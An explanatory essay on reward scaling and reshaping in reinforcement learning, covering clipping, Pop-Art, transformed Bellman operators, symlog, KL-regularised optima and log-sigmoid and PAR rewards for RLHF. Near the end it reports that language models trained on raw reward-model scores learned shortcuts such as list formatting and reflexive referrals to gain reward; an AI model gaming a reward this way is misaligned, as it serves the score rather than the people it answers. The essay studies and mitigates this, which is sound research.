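Only the last row agrees with the original on both choices. Any strictly increasing function applied at that stage would do the same, because each policy already has a single number and the problem is again a choice between certain outcomes. However, a program has to estimate its expected return, and transforming the estimates while it learns causes other problems, which are covered with clipping and compression.

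### What an additive reward assumes

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to determine exactly which goals fit. The four axioms alone don't guarantee that a goal fits, because an outcome is now a whole trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the axioms allow every trajectory to have an unrelated utility. A designer could always reward the program at each step with the change in the utility of its history, but computing that reward might require a record of everything that has happened.

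Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh first add an axiom called memorylessness, under which the past never affects which of two possible futures is better. The utility of a trajectory that starts with step t and continues with τ then has the form

u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t) × u(τ)

where r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Ordinary discounting is the case in which m(t) is the same γ at every step.

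If the multiplier m can vary, the result may be far from a sum. Suppose a traveller takes a scenic road or a dull one to an inn, then eats a good dinner or a poor one. The roads are worth 2 and 1, and the dinners 10 and 3. The scenic road is so tiring that the traveller hardly tastes the food, so m is 0.1 after it and 1 after the dull road. The good dinner is better after either road, as memorylessness requires. But the scenic road and the good dinner together are worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, less than the 1 + 3 = 4 for the dull road and the poor dinner.

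Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get a plain sum, in which every multiplier is 1. Additivity lets a program optimise each part of a trajectory separately and ignore the parts already fixed. The rewards are then unique up to a positive factor, with no added constant, because stopping immediately has a utility of zero. This is the ratio scale that appeared earlier in episodes of varying length. Potential shaping isn't admissible here either, because these preferences also compare trajectories that stop in different states.

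Bowling and colleagues cover discounted and undiscounted sums with a single axiom, temporal γ-indifference. The axiom uses preferences between gambles to compare differences in value. If A is better than B by as much as C is better than D, then an even chance of A or D is as good as an even chance of B or C. The axiom requires that adding a step t to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), a number between 0 and 1. For example, if γ(t) is 1 and two histories are equally likely, it can't matter which of them the extra step delays, even if one is much better than the other.

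They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t), both dependent only on the current step, with

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every history h. They have also formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. Additivity is the case in which γ(t) is always 1, and memorylessness corresponds to letting γ(t) exceed 1.

Some reasonable goals violate one of the axioms, temporal γ-indifference. Bowling and colleagues discuss a program that should take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state. This goal violates the axiom because the right action in one state depends on what the program does in the other.

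Goals with a limit can violate independence. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety margin at zero or above. Plan A earns 1 with a margin of 0. Plan B earns 4 with a margin of −1, which breaks the limit, so A is better. Plan C earns nothing and has a margin of 1. A half-and-half mixture of A and C earns 0.5 on average. The same mixture of B and C earns 2 with an average margin of 0, so it meets the limit and is better than the mixture with A.

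A penalty on the variance of the return can also make the best choice depend on rewards already received. In another of their examples, the program receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses between receiving 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the program does better to choose the opposite of what it first received, which makes the total 1 every time. A policy that sees only the current state can't do this unless the state includes the first reward.

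### Risk aversion and the running total

If rewards add up for long enough, the order of trajectories alone determines the spacing, without any gambles. Skalse and Abate consider two Markovian rewards, meaning rewards that depend only on the current step, with the same fixed discount factor γ of at least 0.5. They prove that if both rewards put all infinite trajectories in the same order by return, then the returns G₁ and G₂ are related by

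G₁ = b × G₂ + a, with b > 0

Discounted weight over time plays the same role here as probability does in gambles. Suppose three actions earn 0, 4 and 9. Repeating the 4 forever gives the same return as some sequence of 9s and 0s in which the 9s carry 4/9 of the total discounted weight. Any other reward that orders trajectories the same way must preserve this tie, so it must put the middle action's reward 4/9 of the way from the lowest to the highest. Taking square roots changes the rewards to 0, 2 and 3, which puts the middle one 2/3 of the way up, so the two returns are no longer equal. The same comparison fixes the reward of every other action between the worst and the best, so only the lowest and highest values remain free.

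The proof requires γ to be at least 0.5 so that sequences of 9s and 0s can produce any share. With γ = 0.4, the first step carries 60% of the weight and all later steps together carry 40%, so no sequence gives an even split. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the threshold is necessary, but the theorem fails for small enough discount factors. With γ = 0.1, rewards of 0, 3 and 10 order all trajectories the same way as rewards of 0, 6 and 10. Under either set, the rewards at the first step where two trajectories differ are at least 3 apart, and later steps can offset at most about 1.1 of that difference. This exception hardly matters in practice, where γ is usually 0.9 or more.

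It follows that no Markovian reward can express standard risk aversion about another reward's return. That would require a second reward whose return is a concave function of the first one's, and the theorem allows only affine functions. Skalse and Abate rule out exponential, logarithmic, quadratic and power utilities, which include the square root. (A companion theorem covers goals that combine several rewards.)

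A risk-averse choice can depend on how much reward the program already has. If it has nothing and maximises the expected square root of its return, it should take a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or 0. If it already has 100, the sure option is worth √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble averages (√111 + √100)/2 ≈ 10.27, so it should gamble. Under a Markovian reward, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and such a policy must make the same choice in both cases.

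The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including ones that can't occur in a given environment. If only some sequences are possible, a designer may be able to use other functions. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the state determines how much reward the program has collected, so a designer can make the new return any function of the old one. Skalse and Abate reply that building such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to do without, and that the same reward would lead to different behaviour in other environments.

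This reply is convincing for a robot that has to work in places its designers have never seen. It is weaker for language models, because their state is the text so far, so only one path leads to each state. If the only reward comes at the end of an answer, the designer can replace the score with its square root without knowing anything about the environment. The optimizer will then favour models that are risk-averse about their scores, whether or not the designer intended that.

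In other environments, a designer can add the running total of rewards, which Ávila Pires and colleagues call the stock, to the state. To apply a function f to the return when there is no discounting, the designer can then reward the program at each step with the change in f(stock). If f is the square root, two rewards of 4 become 2 and 0.83, which add up to 2.83, the square root of 8. The intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential shaping, but the last term remains and is the whole objective.

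With discounting, this works only if some α satisfies f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0) for every total c. That α then becomes the new discount factor. The square root meets this condition with α = √γ, at least in episodes of limited length, but the logarithm and the exponential don't. Ávila Pires and colleagues also tested the running total in a program that learns to play the video game Pong. By changing the starting total, they could make a single trained program aim for and reach different final scores.

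Exponential utility doesn't need the running total if there is no discounting. Let a step earn r, let the rest of the episode return g, and let u = 1 − e^(−λg) be the utility of that rest. Then

1 − e^(−λ(r + g)) = (1 − e^(−λr)) + e^(−λr) × u

This is the memoryless form of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, with a reward of 1 − e^(−λr) and a multiplier of e^(−λr). The reward already collected scales the utility of every possible future by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because they hold the discount factor fixed, while the multiplier here changes with the reward. If the original rewards are discounted, the best action in a state can also depend on how many steps have passed. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a method for that case that uses a different exponential utility at each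 step.

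## What is lost when rewards are clipped or compressed?

The effects of changing rewards are best documented in agents (learning programs) that play Atari video games. Over about a decade, researchers clipped, rescaled and compressed the rewards of the same 57 games and published the results. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) notes that some agents beat human players after less than two hours of play, and that many researchers consider the games saturated. But the published results still show how each change affected what the agents learned to do.

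### From summing points to counting events

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) to play seven games from the screen image. The network estimates the return that will follow each possible action. After each step, training moves the old estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it explores at random.

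The size of each change to the network depends on the gap between its estimate and the target, which grows with the rewards. Atari high scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*), so a step size, the factor that turns errors into changes to the network, can suit one game and ruin training in another. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that doubling the targets quadruples the changes to the network's lower layers, because those changes are proportional to both the error and the last layer's weights, and both grow with the targets. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can therefore make training fail, even though it doesn't change how policies rank.

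Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training so that they could use one step size for all games. (Later versions clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect on whole-number scores.) They acknowledged that this could hurt performance, because the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

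Clipping is monotone but not strictly monotone, so it makes some different rewards equal. Because the agent adds up the clipped rewards, it maximises the number of rewarding events minus the number of penalties, rather than total points. In Ms. Pac-Man, van Hasselt and colleagues report that a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. A ghost can therefore be worth 64 pellets, but after clipping it is worth the same as one pellet, and the agent has no reason to pass up a nearby pellet to chase it. In Pong, clipping changes nothing because every reward is already −1, 0 or 1.

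*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where the reward is the number of pins hit. After clipping, every throw that hits at least one pin earns the same reward, so an agent can learn an optimal policy without ever aiming for a strike. In the paper's comparison on the full Atari game of Bowling, Rainbow, a later version of DQN that clipped rewards, scored 30 points, compared with 35 for random play and 161 for an average human. The paper's own agent, which learned from unclipped rewards, scored 216. It also learned from human demonstrations, so clipping may explain only part of the difference.

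### Rescaling the estimates with Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues looked for a way to keep the true rewards and still use one step size. Their method, Pop-Art, stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the learning targets, and the network learns to predict the normalised target, (target − μ)/σ. To recover a prediction in points, the agent reverses the normalisation:

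prediction = σ × (w·h + b) + μ

Here h is the output of the network's lower layers, and w and b are the weights and bias of its last layer.

When the agent discovers larger rewards, the mean and standard deviation move to new values μ' and σ'. On its own, this would change every prediction, including the correct ones. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer at the same moment:

w' = (σ/σ') × w and b' = (σb + μ − μ')/σ'

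Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and the network's output in some state is 2, so the prediction is 5 × 2 + 10 = 20 points. If μ rises to 20 and σ to 10, the same output would give a prediction of 40 points. The adjustment changes the output to 0, so the prediction stays at 10 × 0 + 20 = 20.

Pop-Art subtracts a mean μ but adds it back before using a prediction in the next target, so the rewards don't change. Adding a constant to every step's reward, by contrast, can favour short or long episodes. Because the scale σ is positive, the action with the highest normalised estimate also has the highest estimate in points.

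Normalising and adjusting the last layer both matter in Pop-Art. In one test, a network was trained to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into ordinary numbers, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Without normalisation, training needed such a small step size that the network barely improved between the large examples. Normalising without adjusting the last layer allowed faster learning, but each large example spoiled the predictions for the small ones. Pop-Art performed much better than both of these alternatives.

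Van Hasselt and colleagues used the median gradient norm in each Atari game to measure the typical size of training updates. Across 95% of games, these norms spanned more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards and almost four with clipped rewards. With Pop-Art and unclipped rewards, they spanned less than two, from about 1 to 20. Clipping limits the size of each reward but not how often rewards arrive, so returns still differ widely between games.

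The effect on scores was mixed. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale normalised to human scores, the median difference was 0.4 percentage points and the mean difference was 34. Pop-Art scored much higher than clipping on Centipede and Gopher, and much lower on Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts.

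In Time Pilot, restoring the true rewards changed the behaviour but lowered the score. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore anything more than about a dozen seconds ahead. The game score has no discount, so neither agent was maximising it, and in this game clipping offset some of the harm done by discounting.

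Scale matters even more when a single network learns many games, because the games with the largest returns dominate the updates. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one agent on all 57 games, using Pop-Art to normalize returns with a separate mean and standard deviation for each game. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, the agent's median score across games was 110% with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. Final tests of the unclipped agent gave 107% or 94%, depending on how the games started. Without Pop-Art, the same agent scored about 60% with clipped rewards and almost 0% with unclipped rewards. Giving that agent a separate value estimate for each game did not help, so the gain came from the rescaling.

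With many games, however, rescaling each game by its own factor can change how policies rank by total reward across games, even though it preserves their ranking within each game. The running mean exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never passed 15 in Bowling. If the agent added up raw points, a small improvement at Crazy Climber would outweigh mastering Bowling. Pop-Art gives the two games similar weight, which is probably what the designers wanted, but that weighting doesn't follow from the scores.

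### Compressing the estimates

Pohlen and colleagues also kept the true rewards, but they compressed the estimates with a function h that shrinks large numbers more than small ones:

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

This turns 10 into about 2.4 and 1,000 into about 41. The network stores compressed estimates. To compute a target, the training procedure converts the best next estimate back into points, adds the reward, and compresses the result:

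target = h(r + γ × h⁻¹(best next estimate))

The rule that computes targets is called the Bellman operator, and this version is called the transformed Bellman operator. Rewards are still added in their original points, so two rewards of 4 are worth less than one of 9. Taking the square root of each reward before adding would reverse that order, because 2 + 2 is more than 3.

In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome, every h⁻¹ exactly undoes the h before it. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the estimates then converge to h applied to the true values. Since h is strictly increasing, the best action still has the highest estimate. The same holds in any environment if h only multiplies by a positive constant.

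When outcomes are random, the agent averages compressed values, and converting that average back does not give the average in points. In the earlier choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0, the sure option is worth h(5) = 1.50, while the gamble averages (2.57 + 0)/2 = 1.29, the value of a sure reward of about 4. The agent therefore takes the 5, although the gamble averages 5.5 points. An agent that maximised the expected square root of its total return would accept the gamble once it had 100 points, but this agent would refuse it however many points it had, because its targets contain only future rewards.

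Compression also greatly weakens the guarantee of convergence. Pohlen and colleagues prove that, when outcomes are random, repeated updates converge to a single set of estimates if the discount factor is below a limit set by the maximum slopes of h and its inverse. For their h, the limit is 1/(0.51 × 100), or about 0.02. They trained with 0.999, which they acknowledge is above the limit, and they note that even below it the estimates may not converge to h of the true values. The proof shows only that a discount factor below the limit is sufficient for convergence, so training can still work above it, as theirs did.

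Atari is a favourable case. Castro notes that the console is deterministic by design, although researchers usually add a random number of idle steps at the start of each game. But the agent sees only the last few frames, so two situations that look identical to it can develop differently, as if by chance. The strongest version of the agent still beat an average human in 40 of 42 games, and replacing the transformed operator with Pop-Art made the results significantly worse. Pohlen and colleagues suspect this happened because the demonstrations contained large rewards from the start, before Pop-Art's statistics had adapted. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, report that compression became the dominant method for agents that learned Atari games from unclipped rewards.

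Compression and Pop-Art both reduce differences in reward size between games, but they struggle when rewards grow within a game. Dann and Thangarajah built a game, Ponglantis, that starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger, once the player has scored 10 points. Pop-Art made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong phase, probably because its standard deviation jumped as soon as the agent reached Atlantis, which shrank the learning signal from Pong to almost nothing. The agent still needed to play Pong well to get back to Atlantis. Compression got somewhat further. When the rewards in Pong doubled with every point the player had scored, both methods essentially failed.

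A logarithm would compress rewards more strongly than a square root, but its inverse is so steep that the convergence proof no longer applies. Dann and Thangarajah instead split each reward into parts between −1 and 1, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, because 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.875 = 6.5. The network learns a separate return for each part, and the agent adds these returns up with the same weights to choose an action. This preserves the expected return even when outcomes are random, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The parts count roughly equally during training, so large rewards can't keep the network from learning about small ones. The resulting agent, Spectral DQN, made considerable progress in both games. In six ordinary Atari games, it clearly beat both older methods in three and lost to one of them in another.

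### Why clipping often did better

In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) found that clipping still significantly outperformed Pop-Art across the Atari games. They suggest that clipping does more than control the scale of rewards, because maximizing the number of rewards is a good strategy in many of these games. There were exceptions such as Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck with a poor policy.

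In another experiment, two agents were applied to 28 simulated control tasks without further tuning. One used Pop-Art and other adaptive components, and the other used clipping and the usual Atari settings. The adaptive agent did much better. This is weak evidence against clipping because the tasks' rewards all lie between 0 and 1, so clipping leaves them unchanged. The agents also differed in how they discounted rewards, repeated actions and processed observations.

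In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) found that clipping raised the mean score more than other ways of handling scale. They explain that many Atari games are designed so that a player who collects rewards often, whatever their size, also scores well. But they say clipping makes a few games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve.

Their own method divides each error, the gap between target and estimate, by a number σ that they compute from the rewards R, the returns G and the discount factor γ:

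σ² = variance of R + (variance of γ) × (average of G²)

The discount factor varies even if the designer fixes it, because it counts as zero on the last step of an episode. Dividing the errors changes the size of the updates but not the rewards or the correct estimates. The statistics cover everything the agent has ever seen, so they change slowly. This helped in Asterix, where the score counter resets at one million, giving the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art, which bases its scale on recent targets, rescaled abruptly after these resets, and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed.

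For an agent with a single set of estimates, return-based scaling made no real difference, probably because Adam, the standard training algorithm, already adapts its step sizes. It helped a lot when one network learned ten sets of estimates, for clipped and unclipped rewards with five discount factors each. For each episode, this agent picked the set that seemed likely to earn the highest true score. It could therefore use clipped rewards to count events where that worked, and unclipped rewards to sum points elsewhere. This seems the best use of clipping, because the agent follows clipped rewards only when it expects them to lead to a higher true score.

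### Reward scale in recent agents

DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, learned more than 150 tasks with one configuration, from Atari games to collecting diamonds in Minecraft. It learns a model of its environment and practises on imagined continuations. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates returns. To handle different scales, it uses a symmetric logarithm and its inverse:

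symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1) and symexp(x) = sign(x) × (e^|x| − 1)

The simplest way to use symlog is to train a network to predict symlog(x) by minimising squared error, then apply symexp to its output. When returns are random, this has the same problem as the transformed Bellman operator, but more severely. The network learns the average of the logarithms, so its estimate for the even chance of 11 or 0 is only √12 − 1, or about 2.5.

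DreamerV3 avoids this for rewards and returns. Its networks predict probabilities for fixed, exponentially spaced values, and the estimate is the average of those values weighted by the probabilities. In training, a return between two of the values is split between them. If the values were 10 and 20, a return of 11 would be given 90% weight on 10 and 10% on 20, which averages to 11. The estimates therefore converge to ordinary averages in the original units, while the size of the updates does not depend on the size of the returns. The table shows where each method's estimates settle for the two options, converted back into points where the method allows it.

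| Method | Sure 5 | Even chance of 11 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rewards | 5 | 5.5 |
| Clipping | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pop-Art or return-based scaling | 5 | 5.5 |
| Transformed Bellman operator | 5 | about 4 |
| Symlog with squared error | 5 | about 2.5 |
| DreamerV3's weighted average | 5 | 5.5 |

DreamerV3 also rescales returns when it trains the actor, because it adds a small entropy bonus for varied actions. Without rescaling, multiplying all rewards by 100 would make the bonus a hundredth as important, as happens with a KL penalty. To prevent this, DreamerV3 divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only if that range exceeds 1, since enlarging tiny returns would also enlarge the noise in them. Doubling all rewards therefore halves the bonus's relative weight when the range is 0.2, but not when it is 50, so the choice of reward unit still affects how much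 the agent explores when returns are small.

These techniques do not always transfer. Sullivan and colleagues added them to PPO and found no gain on Atari when rewards were clipped. Without clipping, the techniques recovered most of the performance that clipping had provided, and symlog contributed by far the most. The modified agent did worse than plain PPO in control tasks whose rewards were already on a similar scale.

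More recent papers use different methods. *Horizon Imagination* (2026) keeps DreamerV3's scaling for the actor but trains the critic with the simpler squared error on symlog values, and reports robust results across reward scales. By the arithmetic above, its critic should undervalue situations where returns depend heavily on chance. *ARROW* (2026), an agent that learns several games without being told which one it is playing, multiplies each game's rewards by a fixed factor, from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing. This preserves the ranking of policies within each game, but the designers need to know each game's reward scale in advance, which they took from earlier runs on single games.

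In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote reinforcement learning algorithms and kept the versions that did best. All but one of the winning programs adopted a loss function that limits the influence of large errors, much as DQN had clipped its errors as well as its rewards. Such a loss can change what the agent learns even though the rewards stay the same. Suppose an action earns 11 with a probability of 40% and otherwise 0, for an average of 4.4. If errors above 1 affect the estimate no more than an error of 1 does, the estimate settles at about 0.67, where 0.6 × estimate = 0.4 × 1. The agent would then prefer a sure reward of 1 to this action. If the limit is 11 or more, the estimate settles at the true average of 4.4. Nine of the winning programs adjusted the limit to the recent size of the errors, which can reduce this distortion when errors are large.

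## What does reshaping a learned reward do when training is held close to a starting model?

An Atari agent can move any distance from its initial behaviour in pursuit of reward, but developers of language models usually add a KL penalty to keep the model close to where it started. They do this because the starting model already writes fluent text and the reward model has learned to judge only text of that kind. The penalty makes the spacing of scores matter even when the model writes one answer and receives one score. Without the penalty, the best policy always writes the highest-scoring answer, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the same policy best. The penalty makes the best policy a mix of answers, in proportions that depend on the gaps between their scores.

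### The best policy under a KL penalty

Consider a single prompt. The starting model writes answer y with probability π₀(y), the trained model writes it with probability π(y), and its reward is r(y). The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers, so the optimizer maximises

sum over y of π(y) × (r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)))

Now multiply each starting probability by e^(r(y)/β), and divide by the total Z so that the results add up to 1:

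π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for r(y) gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put that into the objective, the starting probabilities cancel and what remains is

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so π* is the only optimal policy. Researchers call this change of probabilities exponential tilting. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes it as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. It also notes that PPO and GRPO optimize stand-ins for this objective, so real training runs only approximate the formula.

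Comparing two answers removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If one answer scores β points higher than another, training multiplies the odds that the model writes it rather than the other by e, about 2.7, wherever the two scores fall on the scale. With Bradley-Terry scores and β = 1, the multiplier equals the odds that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. If people prefer it 88% of the time and the starting model writes both answers equally often, the trained model will write it 88% of the times it writes either.

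The reward enters the formula only as r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Scaling rewards by a different factor for each prompt acts like using a different β for each prompt. Adding a constant c to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, because it multiplies each numerator and Z by e^(c/β), which cancels. The constant can differ between prompts. Any other change to the rewards, including scaling them at fixed β, alters the best policy, as long as the starting model gives every answer some probability. The table shows this for three equally likely answers and β = 1.

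| Change | Rewards | Shares of the three answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2 | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| Add 5 | 5, 6, 7 | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| Double | 0, 2, 4 | 2%, 12%, 87% |
| Square root | 0, 1, 1.41 | 13%, 35%, 53% |
| Cube | 0, 1, 8 | under 0.1%, about 0.1%, over 99% |
| Cap at 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 16%, 42%, 42% |

For a fixed β, the rewards for one prompt therefore lie on a difference scale, as Bradley-Terry scores do. Human comparisons determine those scores up to the same constants, so they determine all the reward differences this optimizer uses. The scores can still be wrong about how much better one answer is than another.

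### What a correct order guarantees

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that if a learned reward ranks all answers as the true reward does, the best policy under a KL penalty still has a higher average true reward than the starting model. This policy multiplies each starting probability by a factor that averages 1 and rises with the learned reward. Because the true reward rises with the learned reward, probability can only move from worse answers to better ones.

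The theorem assumes that at least two answers differ in true reward, that the starting model could write any answer, and that training reaches the optimum. It gives no minimum size for the improvement. If the true rewards in the table are 0, 1 and 2, the starting model's average true reward is 1. Training raises that average to 1.58 with the rewards unchanged, 1.40 with their square roots and nearly 2 with their cubes. Training on rewards of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 raises it to 1.0007, which still counts as an improvement.

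The hardest assumption to meet is that the reward model ranks answers correctly. Nishimori and colleagues show that common ways of fitting a reward model achieve this, but only with unlimited comparisons that cover every pair of answers, and they acknowledge that the result doesn't fully carry over to limited data. They use it to defend training losses that recover the ranking of answers but not the spacing of their scores, and that are less affected by wrong labels. In one test, they trained reward models on comparisons of handwritten digits, where larger digits were better, and flipped 40% of the labels. The model trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss ranked 58% of test pairs correctly, and the model trained with the best alternative ranked 71% correctly. Giving up the spacing can therefore be worthwhile when labels are poor, but a spacing must then be chosen before training with a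 penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the optimum depends on it.

### Changing the penalty instead of the reward

The choice of penalty also implies a spacing. The KL divergence isn't symmetric. The penalty above, called reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, while forward KL averages over the starting model's answers. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive the best policy under a forward KL penalty:

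π(y) = π₀(y) × β/(λ − r(y))

Here λ is the number, greater than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, λ is about 2.51 and the answers get probabilities of 13%, 22% and 65%. A reverse KL penalty would give the same probabilities for rewards of 0, 0.51 and 1.59.

Switching from reverse to forward KL has the same effect on the optimum as keeping reverse KL and replacing the reward r with −β log(λ − r). This function is strictly increasing and convex, so it widens the gaps between high rewards relative to those between low rewards. Switching from forward to reverse KL corresponds to a concave function, which compresses high rewards. λ depends on the rewards and starting probabilities for each prompt, so no single function works for all prompts.

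Zhang and Ba extend the result to a family of penalties. One of them, the Pearson χ² divergence, makes the best policy's probabilities rise linearly with the reward, so the three answers get 17%, 33% and 50%. Anyone who claims that the raw Bradley-Terry scores are the only neutral choice would also have to explain why reverse KL is the neutral penalty.

This matters for current practice, because GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty has the gradient of forward KL. A developer who moves from PPO to GRPO may therefore reshape the reward, in effect, without touching a score. Zhang and Ba also compared the two directions directly, in a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions with a search engine. Forward KL averaged 42.3% over seven sets of questions and reverse KL 36.4%, though the gap closed when they added a term that encourages varied output. (In these runs, the penalty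 measured distance from a moving average of the model and not from the fixed starting model.)

### The log-sigmoid of a centred score

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a reward transformation from a goal for training. Suppose each answer is either good or not, and people would judge answer y good with probability p(y). A natural goal is a model that writes what the starting model would write, given that the answer is good. Without any training, one could sample answers from the starting model and keep each with probability p(y), which gives probabilities proportional to π₀(y) × p(y). A tilted model has probabilities proportional to π₀(y) × e^(u(y)/β), where u is the reward used in training. With β = 1, the two agree if u(y) = log p(y). Other values of β make the selection stricter or looser.

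What remains is to get p from Bradley-Terry scores. Wang and colleagues call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that as σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function. The transformed reward is then

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Well below the reference, u rises almost one point for every point of r. Above the reference it levels off and approaches zero.

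Subtracting r_ref, called centring, is necessary because Bradley-Terry scores are fixed only up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose a reward model scores every answer to a legal question 5 points too high. The error cancels if training uses the raw rewards, but not if it uses their log-sigmoid. Two answers that should score 0 and 1 would be 0.38 apart after the log-sigmoid, but with scores of 5 and 6 they are only 0.004 apart, so the model being trained learns almost nothing from legal questions. Centring removes the extra 5 points before the log-sigmoid is applied.

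In the paper's example, people prefer one answer to the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. The raw scores of these answers differ by 2.3, so with β = 1 training multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10. If the scores are first transformed with a log-sigmoid, the multiplier is only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already a good answer, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can detect it reliably.

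The argument depends on the choice of reference, which the preference data and the mathematics don't determine. For harmlessness, the references were variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference was an estimate of the 85th percentile score, based on 64 answers per prompt sampled from the starting model. A lower reference makes the reshaped reward level off sooner.

They tested the transformation with PPO on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-sigmoid shrinks the gaps between scores, so the same penalty strength β would hold the model closer to its starting point than with raw rewards. To test the curve's shape fairly and not just its scale, they tried many values of β and compared models that had moved equally far from the start.

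Two judges scored the results. One was a larger reward model that had learned from the same preference data but played no part in the training, and the other was a larger PaLM 2 model. The transformed reward won under both judges at every distance from the starting model. The scores of its answers also clustered more closely, with fewer very low and fewer very high ones. Models trained on raw rewards had learned shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or advising people to see a therapist or a lawyer, and the transformation substantially reduced both habits. Neither part of it worked alone. Centring on its own changed nothing, as the formula for the optimum predicts, and the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than raw rewards. (Wang and colleagues also add up such rewards for several qualities, which raises separate questions about sums.)

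### Preference As Reward

The log-sigmoid has a ceiling but no floor. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm and use the probability itself:

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

They call this Preference As Reward (PAR), because it is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the answer to a reference. The reference is an answer from the starting model. By default they average over ten references, although one worked about as well. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and is steepest where the answer and the reference have equal scores, which is roughly where training begins.

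For each of the three rewards, the table lists the factor by which training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer against the worse one, given each answer's probability of beating the reference.

| Reward | 0.01 against 0.001 | 0.99 against 0.5 | 0.999 against 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 10 | 99 | 10 |
| Log-sigmoid | 10 | 2 | 1.01 |
| PAR | 1.01 | 1.6 | 1.01 |

Unlike the log-sigmoid, PAR gives terrible and very bad answers almost the same reward. Its curve is flat at both ends, which also weakens the learning signal.

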